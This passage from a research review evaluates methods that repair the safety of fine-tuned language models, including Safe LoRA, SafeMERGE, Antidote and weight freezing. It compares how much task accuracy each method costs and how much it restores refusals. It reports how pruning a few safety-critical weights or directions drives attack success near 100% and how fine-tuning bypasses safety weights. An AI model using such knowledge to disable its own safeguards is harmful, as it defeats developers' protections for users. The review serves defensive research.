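CSULoRA, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues advertise as free of "validation-based threshold selection", still has constants that they fixed in advance and ask the user not to change. One, set to 0.05, limits how strongly the method can shrink an update. Another is a cut-off that determines how many directions count as safe, by keeping enough of them to cover 95% of V's energy. Any of the other methods could also be used with fixed values, and the question would then be how well those values work on new models.

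### What a search costs

Defenders of hard methods have a good reply to the complaint about tuning, which is that trying another setting after training is cheap. In Huang and colleagues' timings, safety training took 0.92 hours, fine-tuning took 0.78 hours and Antidote's pruning took 0.04 hours. The whole process took 1.02 times as long as it would have without pruning. (They print a total of 1.78 hours, but the parts add up to 1.74, which is also what the ratio implies.)

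A company would not repeat the safety training for each customer, so it is fairer to compare pruning with fine-tuning alone. Pruning adds about 5% to the fine-tuning time. Running the full pruning stage for six mask ratios would take about 14 minutes, while fine-tuning the model six times would take 4.7 hours. In practice the search would be even faster, because the same scores can be reused for each cut-off.

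Only edits made after training have this advantage. Methods such as SaLoRA, which make the projection part of training, need a new training run for every setting. At about three hours a run, trying five sizes for the protected subspace would take about 15 hours.

The clock times don't include testing each edited model. With Huang and colleagues' test sets, a search over six ratios on SST2 means generating and judging about 11,000 answers. This is feasible, but it assumes that the company can measure success on the customer's task. That is easy for SST2, where each answer is right or wrong. For a customer who wants a chatbot with a certain tone, there may be no test set, and the harm from a badly chosen threshold could go unnoticed.

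Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings on the same test sets they used for their results, as did the earlier papers they compare with, because the common safety benchmarks have no separate portion for tuning. This inflates the results of every method that has a setting to tune. As a check, they tuned SafeMERGE for Llama-3.1 on 20% of the GSM8K data and tested it on the other 80%. This gave a τ of about 0.7, close to the 0.75 they had used before, and they report that the scores were consistent with the main results. The check is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one task.

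Djuhera and colleagues provide better evidence in their experiments on three sets of questions about telecommunications. They reused the thresholds they had already found for each of the four models and set α to 0.7 throughout. SafeMERGE lost at most 4% of the task gain in all twelve combinations of model and task. A company could therefore plausibly do the search once for each model it offers instead of repeating it for each customer.

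Safe LoRA, run on the same tasks with the same thresholds, should have selected exactly the same layers as SafeMERGE, since both methods use the same cosine test. Yet it lost between 4% and 29% of the task gain and left more unsafe answers in every case. The safety examples can explain why SafeMERGE was safer, but they are a less likely reason for its better task performance, because they contain nothing about telecommunications. A more plausible reason is that averaging keeps most of a layer's update and projection does not. If so, selecting a few layers too many would also harm task performance much less with SafeMERGE.

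## Why can removing unsafe changes also remove task knowledge?

An edit that reaches too many layers hurts task performance only if it deletes useful changes. A precise edit can delete harmful changes without hurting performance if they lie in different directions or different weights from the useful ones, but if the two overlap, it also deletes some task knowledge.

### The condition for a free edit

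Suppose fine-tuning makes a useful change of (4, 0) and a harmful change of (0, 5), so the full update is (4, 5). A projection that removes the vertical direction leaves (4, 0), which is exactly the useful change. Now suppose the useful change is (4, 3) and the harmful change is the same. The update is (4, 8), and the projection again leaves (4, 0). It has removed the harmful change, but also the vertical part of the useful change, which made up 9/25, or 36%, of that change's squared length.

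That share is again a squared cosine, now between the useful change and the deleted direction. With a cosine of 0.6, it is 0.6² = 0.36. With a cosine of 0.1, the share would be 1%, so a slight overlap does little damage.

Projecting onto the line through (4, 3) would keep the whole useful change, but also 36% of the energy of the harmful one. An orthogonal projection can keep all of one change and remove all of the other only if the two are perpendicular. A slanted projection doesn't have this limit. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.75, 0) turns (0, 5) into zero and leaves (4, 3) unchanged, so it recovers (4, 3) from their sum, (4, 8). But building this matrix requires knowing both changes separately, and a company with a finished adapter has only the sum. If that whole update had been useful, the slanted projection would still have cut it to (4, 3), with no gain in safety.

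Pruning a weight, like removing a direction, leaves task performance intact only if the task doesn't need that weight. Antidote's mask probably removes some weights the task needs, because it was only weakly specific to harmful text.

A direction can also matter for safety even if only some changes along it are harmful. *ASCENT* (2026) notes that a task update may contain useful components in the safety-related subspace, and treats a component as harmful only if it points the way that weakens safety. If moving down the vertical axis weakens refusals, moving up it may strengthen them, but an orthogonal projection removes both movements. *SafeAnchor* (2026) relaxes its projection in some layers because a strict one may restrict learning too much where safety and task directions overlap. Both papers offer these points as reasons for their designs, not as measurements of the overlap.

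### What the alignment difference contains

Safe LoRA and SPLoRA take their safe directions from V. But V reflects all the training between the base and aligned versions of a model, including training to follow instructions, to answer in a certain style and format, and often to solve problems.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the base and aligned versions of five models on GSM8K's mathematics problems and AdvBench's harmful requests. Alignment lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 1.74, but it also raised the model's mathematics accuracy from 5% to 20%. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 21% to 47%. Some of this gain may come from learning to present answers properly, which is also separate from safety.

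It is also unclear whether the safe part of an update lies along V's directions or outside them. Safe LoRA keeps the part along them. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues object that a hard projection may discard everything outside the subspace, and a new task has no obvious reason to stay within the directions of earlier chat training. One could equally argue that V's directions encode refusals and that fine-tuning should therefore avoid them, in which case an edit would delete the part Safe LoRA keeps.

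### Projecting onto V's directions and away from them

Ponkshe and colleagues tried both edits. They fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics examples to get a useful update and, separately, on 4,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs to get a harmful one. They then ranked V's output directions by strength and projected each update onto the top 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 99% of them. As controls, they used directions picked at random from V and directions from a random matrix.

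For both useful and harmful updates, the energy that survived rose linearly with the number of directions kept, so a quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the energy. V's top directions held no more energy than random ones, so by this measure neither kind of update has any special relation to V.

The effect on behaviour was different. The table shows what remained after projection onto either the top half of V's directions or half of the directions from a random matrix. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

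| Model | GSM8K, aligned → fine-tuned | Top half of V | Random half | Harmfulness, aligned → fine-tuned | Top half of V | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
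| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

Averaged over the five models, the top half of V kept 47% of the task gain and 54% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 35% and 30% for a random half. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along V's top directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether good or bad.

That reading fits, but the averages also show a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. V's top directions preserved more of both effects than random directions did, and the difference was larger for harm. If this pattern is real, V carries a weak signal about harm, and Safe LoRA uses it backwards by keeping the part of the update along those directions. Safe LoRA's good safety results would then have to come from how much of the update it deletes, as the algebra of its operator C already suggested.

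Ponkshe and colleagues tested the opposite edit, removing V's top directions, on a more realistic update from training data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful. They report that this lowered accuracy faster than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate, even though a weak signal of the kind described above should have helped.

The paper's evidence on removing the top directions is in its plots. The table it cites for this, like the fuller one in the appendix, is captioned as showing the results of keeping those directions instead. The numbers match the captions, because accuracy and harmfulness both rise from the aligned model's values towards the fine-tuned model's as the share of directions grows. Both would fall if the tables showed removal.

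The tables are still useful for the random control, because removing a random half of the directions leaves another random half. With the mixed data, keeping a random half preserved on average 33% of the task gain and 29% of the rise in harmfulness. This supports the claim that the two fall together, but it is a poor trade-off for the user, who loses two-thirds of the task gain.

Some of that loss may not be due to overlap. Keeping 99% of the directions should barely change an update, yet even when the missing 1% was random, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B after mathematics training fell from 81% to 76% or 77%, losing more than half of its seven-point gain. The cause could be rounding, or it could be the formula for the number of directions kept. That formula rounds down and, taken literally, gives zero for any set of weights that forms a single row or column, which removes that set's entire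 update. The comparison between V and random directions should still hold, since the problem affects both, but the absolute losses are probably too high.

Ponkshe and colleagues checked several other explanations. In the two models they examined, projection left scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, about the same, and needless refusals stayed at about 3% to 6%, so projection had not simply broken the models or made them refuse everything. They also projected ten layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B one at a time and found none in which safety could be separated from learning.

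Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to build a purer V by training base models only on safe answers. The results were the same, but this is weak evidence because the training made the models only slightly safer. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, so its V could have captured little about safety. All these experiments also used full fine-tuning. LoRA confines an update to a few directions, and they did not test whether those directions overlap in the same way.

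### Do harmful and useful updates share directions?

Some other set of directions might separate harm from usefulness even if V's don't. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other. From each update they took enough of the strongest output directions to hold a chosen share of its energy, and made them the columns of a matrix Q. The overlap between two updates is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

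where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. The floor and a wall of a room, for instance, are planes that share one line, so their overlap is 1/2. That is less than it sounds, because two random planes in three dimensions have an average overlap of 2/3. In d dimensions the chance level is the larger of k₁ and k₂ divided by d.

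Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The safety update, V, and the harmful update were not the closest pair in any model. They would probably have overlapped most if safety had a distinct region, since V builds refusals and the harmful update destroys them. The useful and harmful updates overlapped more, and in the models with the purer V, the closest pair was the useful update and V.

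The useful and harmful updates in this comparison could resemble each other simply because both started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while V came from a developer's far longer training.

The measure also covers only output directions. For example, an update's only non-zero row might be (4, 3), where the 4 acts on an input the task uses and the 3 acts on an input that only harmful prompts activate. Both numbers feed the same output, so a projection of the form PΔW shrinks them by the same factor, while a projection on the input side can delete the 3 and keep the 4. GuardSpace projects on the input side, so these findings are much stronger evidence against Safe LoRA than against GuardSpace.

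In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the change that makes an adapter safe is the same for every task. In each of eight professional fields, they trained one adapter on the field's data alone and another on the same data plus safety examples. Subtracting the first from the second gives the ideal correction. On Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections for two different fields had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an adapter and its own safe version. They concluded that no single fixed direction can repair every adapter, but accepted that a subspace with more directions might.

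Their figures are more favorable to using a fixed direction than this suggests. If each correction is the sum of a common part and an unrelated part specific to the field, the average cosine between different fields' corrections equals the common part's share of a correction's squared length, about 3%. The common part would then have a cosine of √0.028, or about 0.17, with each correction. Arazzi and colleagues also trained networks to repair adapters. The gentler of their two main networks moved adapters in a direction with a cosine of only 0.10 with the ideal correction, yet it lowered the attack success rate by 22 to 51 points and kept most of the adapters' knowledge. The two cosines may not be strictly comparable, but a correction evidently doesn't need to match the ideal direction closely to restore refusals.

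### Separation in activations

Ponkshe and colleagues repeated their overlap test on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Mathematics questions and harmful requests produced activations in overlapping subspaces, and in some models they overlapped more than two sets of harmful requests did with each other. The researchers infer that language models do not internally separate safe and unsafe prompts.

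This goes too far, because two clusters of points at −5 and +5 on the same line span the same subspace but can be told apart by their sign. Simple classifiers do distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, as in the SaLoRA experiments. Ponkshe and colleagues accept in an appendix that particular activation directions can control refusals in a given model. They object to the stronger idea of a stable subspace specific to safety.

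A separation in activations may not help much with editing weights. Arazzi and colleagues found that their repairs moved the response to harmful prompts along a single refusal direction, and moved it six times as far as the response to benign questions. But the weight corrections differed from field to field.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a subspace linked to emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from training on one narrow task. Blocking weight changes along that subspace barely changed the rate of broad misalignment, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Removing the same subspace from the activations during training prevented the misalignment, but the model no longer learned the narrow task properly. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so they are not an exact comparison.

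### Weights that only safety needs

The best-known evidence for separating safety from other abilities comes from an older study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. In it, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that refusals depend on and other abilities don't. They scored each weight by the size of the product of the weight and its gradient, which estimates how much the model's error would change if the weight were zero. They computed separate scores for refusals of harmful requests and for ordinary instructions, then kept the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. For example, if weights A, B and C matter most for safety, and B, C and D matter most for ordinary answers, only A counts as safety-critical.

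Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat to nearly 100%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues also tried removing directions instead of single weights. Without six safety directions perpendicular to the 96 most useful ones, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests under normal use and kept its 58% accuracy.

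Subtracting the second list was essential, because removing the top-scoring safety weights without checking whether other abilities needed them lowered accuracy to about 35%. Deleting the single strongest safety direction out of 4,096 lowered it to 38%. So most of what matters greatly for safety also matters for other abilities, and finding the part that doesn't takes a careful search. The overlap was smaller in the feed-forward layers, which process each word fragment by itself, than in the attention layers, which combine information from across the text.

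Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern using whole neurons and channels as the units. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of the units served only safety, about 13% served only other abilities, 15% were redundant, and the remaining 71% served both safety and other abilities. Pruning the safety-only units raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66% and lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 56.9%. The study therefore supports both sides, since a small share of units served only safety but most units that served safety also served other abilities.

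If safety depends on so few weights, freezing them during fine-tuning might preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on small samples from Alpaca. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

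Freezing weights helped preserve safety when fine-tuning used ten examples, but did almost nothing when it used a hundred, even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

Li and Kim, by contrast, report that freezing works. They froze the safety units and either 6% or all of the shared units. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 failed to refuse 5.3% of AdvBench requests without freezing, 3.0% with 6% of the shared units frozen, and 2.1% with all of them frozen. Scores on ten general tests were about the same with and without freezing.

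Li and Kim's fine-tuning did far less damage, 5.3% against 94%, which helps reconcile the two results. Freezing helped less when fine-tuning did more damage. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Dolly, the rate was 61.2% without freezing, 51.4% with the lighter version and 40.6% with the heavier one. The heavier version also leaves only 28% of Llama-2's units free to learn. Li and Kim doubled the training time to make up for this, and they measured general ability, so their results don't show how freezing would affect performance on a demanding specialised task.

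### Adding safety without losing ability

Researchers have had more success adding safety to a model without harming its other abilities. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) further trained aligned models on 4,000 attempts to trick them into harmful answers, each paired with a safe reply. With LoRA, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same data made the model just as safe but reduced its MMLU score to 9.3%, partly because the model began refusing harmless questions.

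Their explanation is that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the model's main directions. For each matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the safety update with the eight strongest of the original weights. The largest cosine was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full fine-tuning.

The LoRA figure could be due to chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 such matrices with 64 pairs each, and the largest of those roughly 14,000 cosines would be about 0.06 by chance. The LoRA update therefore seems to avoid the model's main directions about as well as a random update would, and only the full fine-tuning figure needs explaining.

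The study also compares a safety update only with the model's original weights, not with an update that taught a new task. It gives good evidence that a small safety adapter can leave existing abilities intact, but it doesn't test whether harmful changes can be removed from a finished task update.

How developers teach safety may also affect how easily later training destroys it. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) observe that aligned models tend to refuse with the same few phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same words. In their experiments, a model learned a fixed refusal much as it learned an arbitrary fixed sentence, quickly and regardless of the prompt. The two gradients were similar in size and had a cosine of 0.30. Natural answers that explained what was wrong with the specific request produced a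 gradient about an eighth as large and almost perpendicular to that of the fixed refusal. So even a single model may have no one direction that corresponds to greater safety.

They then trained three base models on each kind of answer, followed by 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of answers with a harmfulness score of 3 or more, before and after training on the harmless examples.

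| Model | Fixed refusals | Natural safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues describe this as better retention. All three models ended up safer with natural answers, but they also started safer. The rise was clearly smaller only on Llama-3, at 25.5 points compared with 38. On Mistral it was nearly the same, and on Qwen it was larger with natural answers. Natural answers teach safety better, but these results don't establish that they generally help models retain it.

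### Do the findings conflict?

Wei and colleagues found weights whose removal breaks refusals and little else. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for directions that separate harmful updates from useful ones and found none. Both findings can hold, because a model can easily have such weights without having such directions.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b. It refuses harmful requests whenever a is greater than b, and its skill at a task equals b. The aligned model has a = 1 and b = 0, so it refuses. Setting a to zero ends the refusals without changing the skill, so a is a safety-critical weight in Wei and colleagues' sense. Fine-tuning then raises b to 2 and leaves a unchanged. The model becomes good at the task but stops refusing, and freezing a would not have prevented this. The only change to delete is the one in b, and deleting it removes the whole task gain.

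Raising a to 3 would restore the refusals without reducing task performance. Real models are much more complicated, but several results fit this pattern. Freezing safety-critical weights protected models against only the smallest attacks. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore refusals that benign fine-tuning had overridden. Mou and colleagues were able to make a model safer with little loss of ability.

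*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety and general learning as entangled in the original weights. It rewrites the weights in new coordinates before fine-tuning to keep the two apart.

Deletion does not always hurt task performance as much as it does in the two-weight model. If the training data contains harmful examples unrelated to the task, part of the update may exist only because of them, and removing that part could leave task performance nearly unchanged. Safe LoRA and SPLoRA had this advantage in their main tests, which mixed harmful examples into dialogue summaries. With purely benign data, the harm is a side effect of learning the task, and there may be no separate part to remove.

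## How much task performance is lost in practice?

The most useful measurements of how much an edit reduces task performance after benign fine-tuning come from researchers at Canada's National Research Council, who were not promoting a method of their own.

### Safe LoRA on four tasks with checkable answers

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, object that researchers often choose fine-tuning settings arbitrarily, whereas someone who needs a model for a job would choose the settings that make it best at that job. They chose settings this way for four tasks whose answers a program can check: GSM8K (mathematics problems), ARC (multiple-choice school science questions), Science10k (science questions answered with written reasoning) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). None of the training data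 was deliberately harmful.

They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B. For each model and task, they tried two adapter ranks and two choices of which matrices to adapt, and saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each of five passes through the data. This gave 20 checkpoints for each model and task, and they also applied Safe LoRA to each checkpoint. To measure safety, they asked the models 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks and had Llama Guard 3 classify the answers.

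The table shows four of the sixteen combinations. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers. The LoRA column shows the most accurate of the 20 checkpoints.

| Model and task | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.94% / 5.11% | 68.46% / 6.93% | 67.78% / 3.18% | 49.73% / 2.50% |
| Llama-1B, Science10k | 26.13% / 9.39% | 55.40% / 10.76% | 47.40% / 8.27% | 46.33% / 5.98% |
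| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.70% / 27.01% | 72.78% / 8.46% | 79.08% / 6.94% | 78.09% / 6.59% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.73% / 6.80% | 77.73% / 5.71% | 75.93% / 9.74% | 67.80% / 6.57% |

Fine-tuning raised Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 22.52 points, from 45.94 to 68.46. The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint lost 0.68 points, or 3% of that gain, and the safest lost 18.73 points, or 83%. Hardly anyone would choose the safest checkpoint, because it gave only about a dozen fewer harmful answers out of 1,840 than the most accurate one, which was already safer than the original model.

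On Llama-1B with Science10k, even the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint lost 8 points of accuracy, or 27% of the gain from fine-tuning. Safe LoRA improved both accuracy and safety on Qwen-4B, but it made both worse on Qwen-8B with Science10k, with either of the two checkpoints.

The improvement on Qwen-4B may be partly due to how Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured accuracy before fine-tuning. The original Qwen-8B scored 23.73% on Science10k, no better than guessing among four options, and did worse on GSM8K than the smaller Qwen-4B. The models probably knew more but often failed to give their answers in the expected form. The researchers acknowledge that differences in format may have led them to underestimate performance. If so, fine-tuning taught the Qwen models the format but perhaps weakened some of their mathematical skill, and shrinking the update could have restored the skill without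 losing the format. This is a guess, but it fits Djuhera and colleagues' results with Safe LoRA, which raised accuracy on GSM8K and PubMedQA for both their Qwen models and lowered it for both their Llama models.

### How much of the loss comes from projection?

The 83% figure probably overstates the effect of projection. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the LoRA checkpoint for accuracy and the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint for safety, so the two may also differ in rank, adapted matrices and training length. If the safest checkpoint came from an early pass through the data, some of the 18.73-point shortfall would be due to less training. Scoring each checkpoint before and after projection would isolate the effect of projection.

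Comparing the most accurate checkpoint of each kind is fairer, because that is the one a practitioner would choose. But the best of 20 scores is partly luck. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so an accuracy of 68% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and Llama-8B's loss of 0.68 points could easily be due to chance.

Selecting checkpoints by accuracy also complicates the safety comparison. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and fell later, so a checkpoint's safety depends on when training stopped. In four of the sixteen combinations, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint had a harmful-answer rate over one percentage point higher than that of the most accurate LoRA checkpoint. Projection or a difference in training time may have caused this. The result for Qwen-8B on Science10k is harder to attribute to training time, because even the least harmful Safe LoRA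 checkpoint had a slightly higher rate than the LoRA checkpoint, which the researchers had picked without regard to safety.

### How safety scores mislead

Fine-tuning on ARC or BoolQ teaches a model to answer with a single letter or word, and many of the models then answered everything that way. When asked for help destroying the evidence of a killing, a Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE". Such replies don't help anyone commit a crime, but Llama Guard classified many of them as unsafe, probably because they look nothing like the conversations it was trained on.

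Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, which is high for incoherent answers. The share of answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful rose with perplexity. Training on ARC raised that share from 27.01% to 48.74% for Qwen-4B and from 6.80% to 35.76% for Qwen-8B. The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoints lowered it to 5.75% and 18.62%, respectively. Safe LoRA also made the answers more coherent, so part of this drop probably came from Llama Guard no longer mislabeling incoherent answers as harmful.

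Judges' verdicts also differ on coherent answers. A model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or doing harm, for example by explaining the dangers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore compared Llama Guard with a second judge that checks only whether an answer complies with the request. On models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. For Llama-1B, harmfulness sometimes fell between the first and fifth training passes while compliance rose. Measured harmfulness also depends on the benchmark. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B's harmfulness was well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, two of the four benchmarks.

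Benign fine-tuning sometimes made models safer. Qwen-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 27.01% to 8.46% after fine-tuning on GSM8K and to 14.15% after Science10k, and Llama-8B's fell from 5.11% to 3.62% after Science10k. The cause is unknown. In Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security, LoRA training on benign data raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found the damage from benign data so inconsistent that they mixed in harmful examples to test their method. If fine-tuning has not weakened a model's safety, there is nothing for an edit to repair, and the edit may still reduce the task gain.

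### How task scores mislead

Some measures of task performance barely reflect what a model learned in fine-tuning. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues first considered testing their method on dialogue summaries and Alpaca-style answers, scored with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a text's meaning with that of a reference. The original and fine-tuned models got similar scores, so an edit could have deleted the entire fine-tuning update with little effect on the result. They switched to IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. ROUGE-1, the word-overlap score used in the Safe LoRA and SPLoRA tests, rose by 8 to 18 points with fine-tuning. But a model can raise this score by learning the length and style of the reference summaries, and an edit may easily leave that learning intact.

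Other studies measure general ability, which is a poor substitute for task accuracy. Djuhera and colleagues tested RESTA, a method that moves the weights away from those of a deliberately unsafe model. It lowered Qwen-2.5's GSM8K accuracy from 77.0% to 56.3%, erasing 92% of the gain from fine-tuning, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.8 points. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, found that more than 60% of 24 recent defences were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. They built a toolkit to standardise testing, but it measures usefulness by MMLU and MT-Bench, so it would miss a loss like RESTA's.

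A fine-tuned model can keep most of its task performance yet refuse many more harmless requests, a problem that testing only the task would miss. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B on three benign tasks in turn while mixing in refusals and some helpful answers to harmless prompts. The model scored 53.2 on code completion, compared with 54.1 without the added examples. But it refused 66.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 13.0% before fine-tuning.

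The share of task gain lost is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on accuracy before fine-tuning. A low starting score makes the gain look larger, so the same loss looks like a smaller share of it. Studies report very different starting scores. Djuhera and colleagues measured 73.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured 45.94%. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, measured 18.5%, but they used 200 problems and limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut some short.

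### Other independent retests

Entesari and Fazlyab report the largest losses. They gave three models an extra round of safety training, fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, and then applied Safe LoRA with the cut-off fixed at 0.5. On GSM8K, Qwen-3.5-4B scored 17.0% before fine-tuning, 63.3% after it and 13.5% after Safe LoRA, so it lost slightly more than it had gained. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.5% to 35.5%, then fell to 17.3%. The share of harmful answers also returned almost exactly to its level before fine-tuning.

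An edit that nearly deletes the update would produce this pattern, as the algebra of Safe LoRA's operator C suggests. The amount of harmful data made little difference. With 5% harmful examples instead of 50%, Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy still fell from 66.5% to 14.7%. The extra safety training used adapters of rank 32, which may also have given V even fewer directions than in the tests by Yi and colleagues. Entesari and Fazlyab were presenting a rival method and did not tune Safe LoRA's cut-off.

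Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task accuracy after Safe LoRA, but their results suggest the same kind of partial reversal. Fine-tuning on the three benign tasks raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from 5.8% to 38.3% and lowered its refusal rate on harmless but alarming requests from 72.4% to 11.1%. Safe LoRA with a cut-off of 0.5 brought these rates to 20.3% and 43.7%, each a little over half of the way back to the original model's. It therefore restored some of the original model's needless refusals along with some of its safety.

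On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate rose slightly after the edit with the same cut-off, from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a separate test on one order of the tasks, raising the cut-off to 1.0, which projects every matrix, lowered the rate from 77.5% to 50.4%. This was close to the original model's 52.1%, so full projection again effectively undid the fine-tuning.

In tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues with the same cut-off, Safe LoRA removed 22% of Llama-3.2-3B's gain on IFEval without improving safety, and the attack success rate rose from 60.58% to 62.12%. On Gemma-3-4B, it cut the attack success rate from 48.85% to 4.04% and slightly raised the IFEval score. SPLoRA lowered the attack success rate only to 52.31% on Llama and raised it to 50.19% on Gemma. Both results are far from SPLoRA's original ones.

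Antidote did better in an independent test than in its own paper. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which also introduces a rival method, compares Antidote with two other repairs made after training. It reports that the three methods cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to between 5.4% and 15.3%. It describes their scores on mathematics and general knowledge as equal to or slightly better than those of defences applied before fine-tuning. That comparison leaves out the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much of the task gain pruning removed.

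Li and colleagues retested SaLoRA with 5% harmful data in their survey. The attack success rate was 84% on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model, compared with 94% to 96% with plain LoRA. This supports the view that SaLoRA protects mainly against accidental damage.

### The share of task gain lost across studies

The table applies the same calculation to each published result. A negative share means task performance improved. The first figure for Vishnubhotla and colleagues is from the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint, and the second is from the safest. A dagger (†) marks a gain of five points or less, which makes the share unreliable.

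| Method | Tested by | Task | Share of task gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | GSM8K | Llama-1B 12% / 18%; Llama-8B 3% / 83%; Qwen-4B −42% / −35%; Qwen-8B −15% / 18% |
| Safe LoRA | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Science10k | Llama-1B 27% / 31%; Llama-8B 16% / 24%; Qwen-4B −3% / −3%; Qwen-8B 3% / 18% |
| Safe LoRA | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | ARC | Llama-1B 2% / 10%; Llama-8B 0% / 30%; Qwen-4B 12% / 24%; Qwen-8B −17% / −11%† |
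| Safe LoRA | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | BoolQ | Llama-1B 2% / 5%; Llama-8B 1% / 2%; Qwen-4B 4% / 72%†; Qwen-8B 9% / 25%† |
| Safe LoRA | Entesari and Fazlyab | GSM8K | Qwen-3.5-4B 108%; Qwen-3.5-9B 84%†; Llama-3.1-8B 101% |
| Safe LoRA | Entesari and Fazlyab | SST-2 | Qwen-3.5-4B 64%†; Llama-3.1-8B 71%; Qwen-3.5-9B had no gain |
| Safe LoRA | Entesari and Fazlyab | AG News | Qwen-3.5-9B 38%†; Llama-3.1-8B 54%; Qwen-3.5-4B had no gain |
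| Safe LoRA | Djuhera and colleagues | GSM8K | Llama-2 26%†; Llama-3.1 8%†; Qwen-2 −36%; Qwen-2.5 −5% |
| Safe LoRA | Djuhera and colleagues | PubMedQA | Llama-2 7%; Llama-3.1 11%†; Qwen-2 −53%; Qwen-2.5 −5% |
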